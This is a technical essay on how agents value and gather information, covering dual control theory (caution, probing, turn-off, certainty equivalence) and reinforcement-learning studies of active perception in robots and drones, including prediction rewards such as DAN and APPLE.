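A deadline can make the value of a call fall suddenly. Suppose the parcel must arrive by step 20 and missing the deadline carries a penalty of 50. Without a call, the expected loss is 0.3 × 50 = 15. The last safe moment to call is after five steps, when a locked door adds only ten steps. Calling then reduces the expected loss to 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the call is worth 12. One step later it is worth nothing, so an agent that plans to ask "soon" may ask too late to benefit.

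The calculation also changes if the robot may take the key as a precaution. Suppose taking it carries a penalty of 4, perhaps because the robot has to sign for it. The expected penalty is then 4 for always taking the key, 0.3 × (20 + 4) = 7.2 for leaving it behind without calling, and 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 for calling before deciding, so calling first is slightly better than always taking the key. If the penalty for taking the key were only 1, the robot should take it without calling, since calling first would carry an expected penalty of 2.3. Information is worth less when taking a precaution has a small penalty, just as it is when reacting later has a small penalty.

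With the key at 4, a call from the start is worthwhile only if the chance of a locked door is between 10% and 50%. Below that range the robot should leave the key, and above it the robot should take the key without asking. The answer is most valuable when the chance is one in six, where taking the key and leaving it are equally good on average. It is worth 3.3 there but only 2 at even odds, even though the robot is then most uncertain about the lock. The answer's value depends on how close the decision is, which a training reward for reducing uncertainty can fail to reflect.

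Discounting can stop an agent from seeking information early even when the information is worth far more than the penalty for getting it. Suppose the robot that may not take the key as a precaution incurs the expected loss of 6 as a lump sum when it reaches the door. Calling at the start incurs a penalty of 2 immediately and avoids a loss that the agent values at 6γ¹⁰. The call is worthwhile only if γ¹⁰ is above one third, so an agent with a discount factor below about 0.896 will not call. If each extra step is instead counted when the robot takes it, most of the loss comes even later and the threshold rises to about 0.942.

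A factor of 0.99 discounts less per step, but its effect grows with the number of steps between the look and the benefit. With the door 500 steps away, a call at the start would avoid an expected loss of 300 before discounting. Discounting over 500 steps reduces that to just under 2, so the robot no longer calls. A robot that makes ten decisions a second covers 500 steps in 50 seconds. Even perfect training would produce a robot that reacts late, because reacting late scores higher under its objective.

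### Weighing caution against probing

Listening and calling are separate actions, so the agent can weigh the downside of each against its benefit. In Feldbaum's dual control problem, however, the same action both steers the system and gives the controller information about it. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, say that a control has a dual effect if it affects both the state and how accurately the controller can estimate it.

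To make use of this effect, a controller has to plan for observations it has not yet made. Bar-Shalom and Tse distinguish between "feedback" controllers, which use past measurements, and "closed-loop" controllers, which also account for what future measurements are likely to reveal. (Most engineers use the two terms interchangeably.) A feedback controller will change course when it learns something, but it doesn't take this later adjustment into account when choosing its present action, so it has no reason to act in order to learn.

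Bar-Shalom and Tse's method splits the expected cost of a push u into three parts:

J(u) = J_D(u) + J_C(u) + J_P(u)

J_D is the deterministic part, the cost if the controller's estimates were exactly right. J_C is the caution term and J_P the probing term. For a problem with two periods, they are

J_C = ½ tr[K₁V(1|0) + K₂Q₁]

J_P = ½ tr[A₁V(1|1)]

V(1|0) is the controller's uncertainty about the next state before it makes an observation, and V(1|1) is its uncertainty afterwards. Both are matrices that cover the position and any unknown parameters. Q₁ is the noise in the second period, K and A are weights that convert uncertainty into cost, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A large push through a poorly known mechanism makes the next position harder to predict, which raises the caution term, but it also makes the next observation more informative, which lowers the probing term.

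The controller compares many candidate pushes before choosing one. For each candidate, it predicts the next state, plans the remaining pushes as if nothing were uncertain, and approximates the effect of uncertainty around that plan. It applies the push with the lowest total, observes the result, and repeats this in the next period.

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested the method on a system whose position x changes according to

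x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + c + noise

over two periods, starting from zero. The controller knows that a is 0.7 and that c, a constant drift, is 3.5. It doesn't know b, the strength of its push, and its estimate has a variance of 0.5. The cost is half the sum of the squared positions and the weighted squared pushes. In Case I, the controller's estimate of b is −0.5, so it expects a positive push to counteract the drift. In Case IV the estimate is 0 and pushes are cheaper. The table gives the first push that each controller chose and its average cost over 10,000 simulated runs.

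| Controller | Case I: push | Case I: cost | Case IV: push | Case IV: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its estimate as the truth | 2.53 | 18.16 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 1.71 | 17.24 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Three-part cost | 1.33 | 17.35 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best push found by simulation | 1.63 | 17.23 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

Caution matters most in Case I. The best push is about a third smaller than the push calculated by ignoring uncertainty, and the cautious controller comes within 0.01 of the lowest cost without planning for information. It learns about b simply because it has to push against the drift, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call accidental learning. The controller with the three-part cost shrinks its push too far and does slightly worse than the cautious one.

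In Case IV, the direction in which a push will move the system is unknown. The best estimate is that pushing has no effect, so both the overconfident and the cautious controller do nothing. This gives them no information about the effect of pushing, so they let the system drift in the second period as well. Their loss is 37% above the optimum.

The best push has a size of 1.67 and is equally good in either direction. It cuts the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06. It raises the expected cost of the first period by about 1 but lowers that of the second by about 7.5, because the controller can then push the right way.

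MacRae's and Chow's algorithms also chose zero in Case IV, although both were designed to allow for learning. The symmetry of the problem may explain this. Small pushes to the left and right have equal expected costs, so the cost curve is flat at zero, and a method that examines only the slope there would stay at zero.

Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that caution outweighed probing in six of their seven cases. Case VII complicates that count. Its cost function ignored the position after the first period, so the controller could experiment then with little penalty. The best push was 0.85, compared with 0.34 for the controller that ignored uncertainty. The controller with the three-part cost chose only 0.08 and had the highest cost, so its approximation can get the balance between caution and probing badly wrong. With only two periods, a controller also has little time to benefit from what it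 learns in the first, and Bar-Shalom and Tse recommended tests over longer horizons. Their example shows that failing to probe can raise the cost substantially, but seven hand-picked cases can't show how often that happens.

### How caution can stop an agent from learning

A cautious controller can get stuck even if its estimate of b is not zero. In Klenske and Hennig's simpler system, which has no drift, the cautious push was −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²), where μ is the estimate of b, σ² its variance and U the weight on the cost of pushing. The effect on learning is easiest to follow through the precision, 1/σ², which is high when the controller knows b well. After a push, the new precision is

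1/σ² + u²/Q

where Q is the variance of the noise. The precision gained depends on the square of the push, so half the push gives a quarter of the information. When σ² is large, the cautious push is roughly −aμx/σ². Doubling the variance then halves the push and cuts the gain in precision to a quarter.

These formulas also give a limit on how fast a cautious controller can learn. One push lowers the variance by u²σ⁴ / (u²σ² + Q), which is less than u²σ⁴/Q. Since the size of the cautious push times σ² is always less than that of aμx, the reduction in one step is always less than

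(aμx)² / Q

no matter how large the variance is. A controller that ignores its uncertainty has no such ceiling, because it pushes just as hard when σ² is large, and one push always brings the variance below Q/u².

If b is constant, slow learning may be tolerable. But b often changes, as when a motor wears or a floor gets wet, and the change adds uncertainty at every step. Suppose it adds 1 to the variance each time, and a, μ, x, U and Q are all 1. The limit above is then 1 as well, so the cautious controller can't keep up with the added uncertainty. If the variance starts at 8, it rises to 8.4, 8.8 and 9.2 over the next three steps while the controller's pushes get smaller. The overconfident controller, pushing with a steady force of 0.5, brings the variance down to about 2.6 and keeps it there.

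This failure has been called the turn-off phenomenon since at least Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). It can be temporary. As the system drifts away from its target, x grows, the pushes grow with it, and the controller starts learning again, but only after the error has become large. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, notes that turn-off usually happens when b or the control signal is small, as the formula for the limit suggests, and recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters hardly change.

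A robot on a possibly icy floor could have the same problem. If it takes tiny steps because it doesn't know how much grip it has, none of them will test the grip, and it may shuffle across a dry warehouse all day. Its caution prevents it from finding out that there is no hazard, though an observer might well see that caution as foresight because the robot is acting before any hazard appears.

### When probing is worth nothing

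Some agents can ignore all this, because nothing they do affects how much they will know. Imagine a vehicle that steers along a line using a position sensor with the same error everywhere. Steering left changes where the vehicle is but not how accurate the next reading will be. If its movement is also linear and all the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the next reading gives

½ ln((Σ + R) / R)

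nats of information, where Σ is the variance of the predicted position and R that of the sensor error. The predicted position itself doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the steering.

If the cost is also quadratic, the best controller acts exactly as it would if its current estimate were certainly true. This property, called certainty equivalence, lets engineers design the estimator and the controller separately, and it makes probing pointless. The controller that failed in Bar-Shalom and Tse's Case IV also treated its estimate as the truth, but this was unjustified because its pushes affected what it would learn about b.

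Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, tried to state exactly when the shortcut is correct. Under their theorem, for linear systems with a quadratic cost and almost any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence holds whatever the weights in the cost if and only if past controls have no effect on the variance of the estimate.

Nearly fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found that half of this theorem is false. Certainty equivalence does follow if the controls have no such effect, but it can also hold when they do. In their counterexample, a controller starts with an estimate of zero and no measurement. After the controller first acts, a sensor reports only whether the position is positive or negative. The report is most informative if the controller doesn't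 push, because both answers are then equally likely. A push in either direction makes the answer more predictable, so the report is less informative. A controller that takes its estimate of zero as the truth wouldn't push anyway, so the best action for steering is also the best one for learning.

Probing is worthless if the agent's actions can't change its uncertainty. Even if they can, probing may not be worthwhile, because the agent might get the best information without trying.

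Constant sensor error is a strong assumption, since most cameras capture less detail from farther away and microphones pick up less in a noisy room. Corva dropped this assumption in active inference, a theory in which an agent scores each action by a combination of progress towards its goals and expected information. Earlier work had proved that such an agent has no incentive to explore if its world is linear and Gaussian with constant noise. Corva points out that this is essentially certainty equivalence, rediscovered in another field. Letting the sensor error depend on position restores the incentive, even if everything else stays linear and Gaussian.

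In Corva's example, the agent gets three times as much information at position 0 as at position 2. The value of that information depends on what the agent can do with it, as well as on the number of nats. Suppose the agent next gets one free push to bring its position to zero. The expected squared error it can't remove equals the variance left after the observation, which is 0.67 if it observes from position 0 and 1.43 if it observes from position 2. Observing from position 0 therefore reduces the expected squared error by 0.76. If the noise were the same at every position, the choice would make no difference to this error.

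Corva also simulated two agents in a maze with a reward in one of two arms. The agents were identical except that one treated a cue as clearer from nearby and the other assumed it was equally clear everywhere. Both headed for the arm that seemed more likely to hold the reward, which also contained the cue. The first agent learned from the cue that the reward was in the opposite arm and crossed over. The second reached the same place but kept its first guess, because its model gave the cue no extra weight there.

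When Corva moved the cue away from the route to the likely arm, the agent did not begin the detour to reach it. Information gain favoured moving towards the cue by 1.72 nats, but the goal favoured moving the other way by 4.49. The agent planned only one step ahead, so it counted the information it would gain on that step but not what that information would be worth on later steps. A longer planning horizon might lead the agent to take the detour, but Corva did not test one.

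### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, observes that the optimal solution is fairly easy to characterise but hard to compute. The agent must choose the action with the lowest expected total cost, assuming it will choose equally well at every later step using what it has learned by then. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, attribute the difficulty to the way minimising and averaging alternate. Each choice depends on an average over future observations, and each of those observations leads to another choice.

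Klenske and Hennig's system runs into this at the second step, although it has only one position and one unknown number. The last push is easy to find, because the cautious formula is optimal there. But that formula uses the estimate of b and its variance, which depend on the first push, the true b and the noise. The estimate appears in the numerator of the formula and, squared, in the denominator. To evaluate the first push, the controller must average the square of this fraction over all possible values of b and the noise, and that average has no closed-form expression.

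Sampling can handle two steps but becomes infeasible over longer horizons. If a program tries 100 pushes at each step and samples 100 outcomes for each push, it needs 10,000 evaluations for one step and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

Another approach is to calculate the best action for every possible belief in advance and look it up later, but the table can be too large to compute. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method could handle a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. A Gaussian belief about those nine quantities has nine estimates and 45 variances and covariances. A table with only ten values for each of these 54 numbers would have 10⁵⁴ entries.

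The number of possible plans also grows very quickly in problems with only a few discrete states. In the tiger problem, the agent has three actions and might hear either of two sounds. A two-step plan consists of an action now and an action for each sound, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. For five steps there are more than 600 trillion. Most plans are useless, and an algorithm can discard those as it goes. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-step plans are ever the best choice.

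A small diagram can represent the tiger policy by tracking how far one side is ahead, so an agent can follow the policy without calculating probabilities. But there is no known limit on how large such a diagram can get for a problem of a given size, and for some problems with only two states, no finite diagram is enough.

In practice, engineers approximate. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller took about 45 seconds on a 1970s mainframe to complete a 20-period run with the nine quantities above. According to Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002), many other methods start from a cautious controller and add probing. They may limit how uncertain the controller can become, reward it for better estimates or add small disturbances to its commands. More recent methods also limit the harm a probe can do.

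Ritschel's lecture gives a formula that covers the range from caution to probing with a single setting, ρ. If b is the only unknown, it becomes

u = μe / (μ² − ρσ²)

where e is the change that the controller wants to produce. Setting ρ to −1 gives a cautious controller and 0 gives one that ignores its uncertainty. A positive ρ gives one that pushes harder when it knows less. With μ and e both 1 and σ² at 0.5, the three pushes are 0.67, 1 and, for ρ = 1, 2. The formula needs no planning ahead, but somebody has to choose ρ, and the push grows without limit as ρσ² approaches μ².

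The formula also fails where probing matters most. In Case IV the estimate μ is zero, so the push is zero even if ρ is positive. Adding a random disturbance would get that controller moving and learning. But a constant disturbance doesn't depend on how the information will be used, so it disrupts control just as much after the controller has learned everything it needs.

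## Training on the task reward alone

If training can estimate what information is worth, a designer doesn't have to calculate it. In the simplest approach, the agent gets no reward for gathering information, but it needs information to do its tasks well. When gathering information leads to a better decision, the agent gets more reward, and training makes it more likely to gather that information again.

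In *LEAP*, Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026) used this approach for a simulated four-legged robot whose camera turns independently of its body. The robot starts on unfamiliar terrain and has to reach a marker whose position it doesn't know. Ten times a second, a single policy sets the robot's forward speed and turning rate and the camera's pan and tilt.

### Terrain that a level camera misses

The robot can't step sideways, so turning the camera is its only way to look around without changing course. A program generates five families of terrain. "Islands" has platforms surrounded by moats with narrow crossings, and "crests" is a slope with sunken bridges that are visible only from close up. "Pillars" is a field of columns with open and dead-end alleys. In "bridges", one of two bridges has a pit that stays hidden until the robot is near. In "decoys", the robot starts between two platforms,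 with the goal on a random side. Each platform has three bridges leading to it, only one of which is clear.

Stepping over a drop of more than 0.4 m counts as a fall and ends the episode, so the robot has to see a pit before reaching it. It also can't rely on a fixed habit. On decoys, a robot that picked a side and a bridge at random would be right one time in six. If the middle bridge were usually clear, the robot could do well by always taking it and would gain little from looking.

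In *ActiveArena*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for tasks of this sort, which they built for a two-armed robot. The first view must not be enough to choose the right action, and the robot must be able to get the missing information. That information must still matter after the robot looks away, and must affect what it does next. A builder can check such a task by removing the agent's control of its viewpoint. When Li and colleagues did this, average success fell from 63.0% to 0.3%. Their robots learned by copying demonstrations, but the check works just as well for agents trained on reward.

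### A reward that ignores the camera

LEAP's main reward is for progress. Let φ(x) be the cost of the cheapest safe route from position x to the goal, which is roughly its length, with extra for slopes and for walking close to an edge. The progress reward at each step is

(φ(xₜ₋₁) − φ(xₜ)) / φ(x₀*)

where x₀* is the terrain's standard starting point, at the far end of the route. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last positions. If the robot backs up to look round a pillar and then returns, it loses some reward and regains the same amount. It also gets 1 for reaching the goal, −2.5 for a fall and −0.002 for each step.

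With LEAP's discount factor of 0.99, a two-second detour reduces the value of everything after it by 18%. For a robot that starts at the far end and makes steady progress to the goal in 16 seconds, the total loss is about 0.14. A fall five seconds ahead would lose about 1.9, including the missed progress and bonus. The detour is worth making if it reduces the chance of falling by about 8 percentage points or more. Turning the camera while walking takes no extra time, so the robot loses only what it would have seen in the original direction.

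This reward has no term for the camera, but the simulator computes φ from a complete and accurate map of the terrain. A robot that chooses the right bridge therefore starts receiving more reward within seconds, long before it reaches the goal. Somebody training a robot in a real building would rarely have such a map.

### Why moving a camera can hurt before it helps

Gökbakan and colleagues write, "Moving the sensor hurts before it helps." A network trained on pictures from a level camera learns what a pit looks like from that angle. When the camera tilts, the same pit has a different shape and position in the picture, so the network may choose worse actions even though the new picture contains more useful information. If it does, the reward drops, training makes tilting rarer, and the network never gets enough tilted pictures to learn how to use them.

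Earlier experiments fit this account. In *Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions*, Cheng, Agarwal and Fragkiadaki (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to push an object to a target. When nothing blocked the view, an agent that also controlled its camera learned more slowly than one with a fixed camera, but it learned much faster if it first practised with the camera held still. When other objects blocked the view, no agent learned from scratch. After practice in uncluttered scenes, the agent with a movable camera succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a fixed camera. A camera that moved at random did no better than the fixed one, so extra viewpoints alone did not improve performance.

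Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, found a more severe problem. On five simulated robot-arm tasks, a single policy that controlled both arm and camera, trained on the task reward alone, scored below policies that used any of three fixed cameras. In door opening it scored 23, while the fixed-camera policies scored between 136 and 241. The changing viewpoint may not be the only cause. Controlling a camera also gives the agent many more combinations of actions to try, which is how Shang and Ryoo explain a similar failure in Atari games. Their robot-arm agents also trained for only 100,000 steps, while LEAP's trained for 900 million.

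LEAP avoids the problem by giving the network a map instead of the camera's pictures. A program uses the camera's known position and angle to convert each depth reading into a point in space, then adds that point to an overhead map centred on the robot. A patch of ground gets the same kind of entry whichever direction the camera saw it from, so moving the camera changes which parts of the map are filled in but not how the network reads them.

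There are two of these maps, a fine one 3.2 m across with 10 cm cells and a coarse one 19.2 m across with 60 cm cells. Each cell holds an estimated height, the uncertainty of that estimate and the number of camera rays that have hit the cell. It also records the robot's trail and any sightings of the goal. An unseen cell defaults to flat ground with a standard deviation of 1 m and a ray count of zero, so the network can distinguish ground that looked flat from ground the cameras haven't seen. The maps are a rough form of belief and also serve as the policy's memory. Readings lose half their weight in about one second on the fine map and seven seconds on the coarse one.

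Gökbakan and colleagues did not train a version on raw pictures, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed. *LoGo* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers another solution. It trains a humanoid robot that can turn its head, also without any reward for looking, and feeds depth images directly into the robot's neural network. A separate part of the training pushes the network's learned memory to match the true terrain around the robot and under its feet. This may serve some of the same purpose as LEAP's maps by keeping the memory useful wherever the head is pointing.

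### Starting close to the goal

An untrained policy placed at the far end of the terrain would almost never reach the goal. LEAP therefore uses a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that become harder as the agent improves. The robot first starts near the goal. After each success, its starting point moves farther from the goal by 5% of the route. The starting point moves closer by the same amount if the robot falls, or if time runs out before it has covered half the distance. The time limit grows with the distance, from 40 to 150 seconds. Training took about 20 hours on one GPU and simulated nearly three years of robot time.

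The curriculum also shaped where the robot looked. The finished policy begins an episode by surveying the terrain, which suits a distant start. When the robot started at a tenth of the full distance from the goal, it ran out of time in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 0.3% from the full distance. At close range, the marker was often steeply above the camera, where the robot had rarely needed to look. For starts within about a third of the full distance, a camera that swept back and forth in a preset pattern did better than the learned policy.

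### Learned gaze against sweeping and staring ahead

Gökbakan and colleagues compared the learned gaze with a fixed level camera, a scripted sweep and a version that received the true maps. They trained each version five times and tested it on 100 new layouts from each family, with the robot starting from the far end. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

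| Terrain | Fixed camera | Scripted sweep | Learned gaze | True maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 5.8 | 68.4 | 86.5 | 94.9 |
| Crests | 2.5 | 79.1 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| Pillars | 97.7 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Bridges | 36.6 | 85.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 |
| Decoys | 29.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 | 95.3 |
| Mean | 34.5 | 74.2 | 92.7 | 97.3 |

The fixed camera failed on islands and crests because the crossings lay below its view. The learned gaze mostly pointed forward and down. A fixed camera tilted downwards might have found many of the same crossings, but Gökbakan and colleagues tested only a level one, so the 58-point gap probably overstates the benefit of moving the camera. The sweep is a better comparison because it eventually covers the whole scene.

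Its weakness is that the camera may be pointing elsewhere when the robot reaches a bridge. A full sweep from side to side and back takes 12 seconds, and readings on the fine map lose half their weight in one second, so the earlier readings of the bridge may have faded by then.

On pillars, sweeping the camera was worse than keeping it fixed. The pillars are tall enough to appear in a level view, and a fixed camera turns with the robot's body, so it already shows the robot what it needs. Sweeping turns the camera away from the obstacles ahead. The sweep's results on pillars varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Pillars doesn't require active perception by the ActiveArena check, since taking away control of the camera makes almost no difference.

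During training, the robot was modelled as a simple body gliding over the ground. Gökbakan and colleagues then used the unchanged policy to steer a full simulated quadruped, which could slip or trip, while a separately trained policy moved its joints. Average success was 92% with learned gaze, 79% with sweeping, 38% with a fixed camera and 94% with true maps. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the robot could now recover from some stumbles. The methods kept the same order on average but not on every terrain. On crests, learned gaze and sweeping both reached 90%.

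Learned gaze also added little time. In the full-body tests, the median successful run with learned gaze took about three to four seconds longer than with true maps on four of the terrains, and about a second less on decoys. Sweeping robots took far longer, with a median of 34 seconds on islands compared with 16 for learned gaze.

### What happens when the answer is free

The version with true maps had the same movable camera and nearly the same network, but its camera drifted into a corner of its range and stayed there. The robot already had all the information that looking could provide, so its reward didn't depend on where the camera pointed, and it never learned to look. This is good evidence that the other robots' gaze came from the demands of the task, since a movable camera alone didn't produce it.

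A builder can cause the same failure by accident. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator that gives it the state of the lock as an input. It will learn to fetch the key when it needs it and never to call the porter. If the real building doesn't supply that input, the robot won't have learned to check. LEAP guards against this by hiding the true map from the part of the network that chooses actions and using it only in the part that estimates future reward during training.

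### How an agent comes to look late or never

LEAP's terrains contain hazards in every episode. If the corridor door were locked in only one training episode in a thousand, a robot that never checked would lose almost nothing, and one that tried checking would nearly always find the door open. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a related failure in a game where a key usually works and the agent must switch to a hammer when it doesn't. When the agent had rarely seen the switch before reinforcement learning, training reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine switching rules and 53 learned all of them. The agent in this game switches tools only after a failure, but early checks probably have the same problem, since training can strengthen only what the agent sometimes tries and benefits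 from.

Making the hazard very common doesn't solve this. In the corridor example, a robot that finds the door locked more than half the time should take the key without checking. To learn to check, it needs to encounter both locked and unlocked doors often. It may then check too much in a building where locked doors are rare.

Episodes also have to last long enough for the agent to benefit from the information it gathers. A corridor robot whose training episodes end after eight steps never reaches the door, so it can't learn that the lock matters. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* tested a similar effect by changing how long a small grid world stayed the same. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and ideal behaviour scores 1, the trained agent scored 0.67 when each grid lasted 30 episodes on average and about 0 when the grid changed after every episode.

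The discount factor sets a second time limit. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for LEAP, or ten seconds. If the same robot made 50 decisions a second, the horizon would shrink to two seconds and early looks would lose much of their value, as in the earlier calculation for the corridor. The short horizon is less of a problem for LEAP because its progress reward soon reflects the benefit of a good look. A task that gives reward only at the end would need a discount factor closer to 1. The grid-world agent's score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 when its training ignored reward from later episodes. The same change caused no appreciable loss on a simpler slot-machine task, because the agent still varied its choices while it was unsure.

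Without memory, an agent can use information only while it is looking at it, so it has little reason to look early. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) tested the effects of memory and camera control separately. They trained four versions of a simulated drone to fly through a corridor with 30 obstacles, with and without camera control, and with and without a small map of recent depth readings. None of the versions was rewarded for looking.

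| Drone | Crashes without map | Crashes with map |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 32.4% | 4.8% |
| Movable camera | 16.3% | 2.6% |

The map prevented more crashes than the movable camera did. A drone that looks to the side loses sight of the obstacle in front of it, so it needs some record of where that obstacle was. An agent also has to remember what it saw until it makes its decision. In the grid world, cutting the agent's memory to a quarter of its length reduced its score from 0.67 to 0.12.

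An agent may never learn to look for information if looking greatly lowers its reward at first, even when the information would more than make up for the loss. As with the agent learning to cook in unfamiliar kitchens, training removes the looking before the agent can learn to use what it finds. Norman and Clune (2023) showed this in *First-Explore, then Exploit* with a set of slot machines. One always paid 0.5. The others paid nothing on average, but the best of them usually paid more than 0.5. In four of five training runs with a standard method called RL², the agent learned to use only the safe machine and scored 50 over 100 pulls. A method that trained exploring and exploiting separately scored about 128. When the safe machine paid nothing, so that trying the others didn't lower the average reward, agents trained with RL² learned to explore too.

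One remedy is to reduce the penalty for looking during training. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) trained a mechanical eye to help a robot arm copy human demonstrations, and rewarded the eye when the arm predicted the right movements. They froze the task for the first 30 frames of each training run so that the eye could search before the arm had to act. The eye learned to find a towel and then, once the arm had grasped it, to look for the bucket where the towel belonged. But if looking carries no penalty in training and slows the agent down in use, the agent may look too often.

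Some measurements cause harm that appears only later. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a health app that can survey its users to learn how they are doing, but each survey risks making later outcomes worse. An agent with a short horizon could ask too often because it would count the benefit of the answer and miss most of the harm.

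### From designed terrain to real streets

Gökbakan and colleagues tested LEAP only in simulation. The test layouts were new but came from the same five generators as the training terrain, and no test included an unfamiliar kind of hazard. The ground never moved, and the maps can't represent anything overhead, such as a low beam. A robot trained this way might have no reason to look for a swinging door. In Li and colleagues' ActiveArena tests, the best robot's average success rate fell from 63.0% to 47.6% when the backgrounds, lighting and clutter changed, though that robot had learned from demonstrations.

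The LoGo humanoid has gone further, completing all 30 of the outdoor walks that Li and colleagues sent it on. The walks were 170 to 200 m long and took place by day and night and among pedestrians. They followed three routes in one area, and the robot was given the direction of its goal, which LEAP's robot had to discover. Li and colleagues did not test a fixed-head robot outdoors for comparison. In simulation, on new combinations of obstacles, the robot succeeded 93.4% of the time with a movable head and 78.4% with a fixed one. Giving the fixed head a view three times as wide made its results worse, apparently because the larger or blurrier images were harder to learn from.

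LoGo's head also turned before its body. Across 21 turns in simulation, the head had rotated an average of 31° towards the new direction when the body began to turn, and its movements led the body's by about 0.32 seconds overall. Even with that lead, the robot may look too late to avoid a hazard. Neither study measured how long before the last safe moment the robot looked, and a success rate doesn't show whether it looked three seconds before reaching a pit or only at its edge.

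## Adding rewards for information or novelty

LEAP's robot learned to look because a good look soon led to more progress. In many tasks, the benefit comes too late or too rarely for training to connect it with the look. A designer can then reward the information itself. The reward can be for learning one specific thing, such as whether the corridor door is locked, or for encountering anything unfamiliar.

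### Why rewarding predictions encourages looking

The entropy of a belief measures how uncertain it is. For a belief b over the possible answers y, it is

H(b) = −Σ b(y) log b(y)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. A belief at even odds between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a belief held with certainty has an entropy of 0. In *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization*, Sharafeldin, Imam and Choi (2023) score each action by the current entropy minus the average entropy expected after the next observation. To calculate this, an agent needs an explicit belief and a model of what it might observe, and both are hard to obtain when the observations are camera images.

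It is simpler to make the agent predict the answer. Suppose it gives each answer a probability q(y) and receives log q(y) as its reward, where y is the true answer. If its observations support the belief b, its expected reward is

Σ b(y) log q(y) = −H(b) − KL(b‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the belief. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the agent does best to predict exactly what its observations support. Its expected reward is then −H(b), and it can earn more only by making observations that reduce the entropy.

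Suppose the delivery robot starts at even odds about the lock and can read a worn status panel that is right 90% of the time. Its expected reward is −1 before it reads the panel. Afterwards its belief is 90/10 one way or the other, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so reading the panel gains 0.53 bits. The robot gets this gain only if its predictor interprets the panel correctly. If the predictor still gives 50/50, the gain is zero, and if it gives an overconfident 99/1, the gain is only 0.32 bits. The robot therefore has to learn to check the panel while it is still learning to interpret it.

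### Deep anticipatory networks

In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) worked out how closely a prediction reward matches negative entropy and built a training method on the result. Earlier researchers had rewarded correct predictions, for example in image-recognition systems that look at one patch at a time, but mostly without connecting the reward to negative entropy.

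The deep anticipatory network (DAN) has two parts, neither of which has to calculate a belief. A Q network chooses the next sensor, and an M network predicts the unknown quantity from the readings so far. The M network learns from labelled examples, while the Q network gets a reward of 1 when the M network is right and 0 otherwise.

This all-or-nothing reward is cruder than the logarithmic one. Its expected value is the probability of the most likely answer, so a signal that can't change the best guess doesn't raise it on average. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the door is locked, and a signal is right 70% of the time. "Locked" remains the better guess whatever the signal shows, so the robot would still be right 80% of the time and gains nothing by checking. The expected logarithmic reward would rise by about 0.08 bits. That small gain can matter, because two "open" signals in a row would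 change the guess. Satsangi and colleagues suggest offering the agent several kinds of prediction with different rewards, including an option to abstain, which brings the total reward closer to negative entropy.

One test of DAN used recordings of people walking through a shopping mall. At each of 12 steps, the agent chose one of ten cameras and predicted which of 2,500 floor cells a person occupied. On 500 test tracks, DAN did better than random camera choice and better than an agent rewarded for choosing a camera that had the person in view. That second agent had no M network and gave the raw camera reading as its answer, so its reward may not be the only reason it did worse.

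In another test, the agent uncovered a handwritten digit patch by patch and predicted the digit after each of 12 glimpses. It averaged more than 10 correct predictions, so it usually needed only one or two glimpses. Agents rewarded only for the final prediction learned more slowly. Rewarding the prediction at every step also encourages the agent to gather information early, because identifying the digit at step 3 instead of step 9 earns six more points. But it does so even when nothing depends on an early answer, and the task has no point at which waiting becomes unsafe, so the agent can't learn to recognise one.

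### Learning to identify objects by touch

Schneider, de Farias and colleagues (2025), in *APPLE*, used a prediction reward to train simulated robots that feel objects, and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. At each step, the agent moves a sensor and predicts some property of the object. Its reward is

r − ℓ(y*, y)

where the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction y is from the true answer y*, and r is any other reward. In the main experiments, r served only to regulate the size of the movements.

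A prediction doesn't change the world, so training can handle it separately from movement. Supervised learning improves the predictions, while reinforcement learning trains the agent to make movements that lead to smaller prediction losses. Predictions and movements both come from the same transformer, a network that processes the whole sequence of touches and sensor positions. Schneider and colleagues built versions on two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and CrossQ, which store and reuse old experience. The program recalculates the loss whenever it reuses an experience, because a touch that was useless to an early predictor may be informative to a later one.

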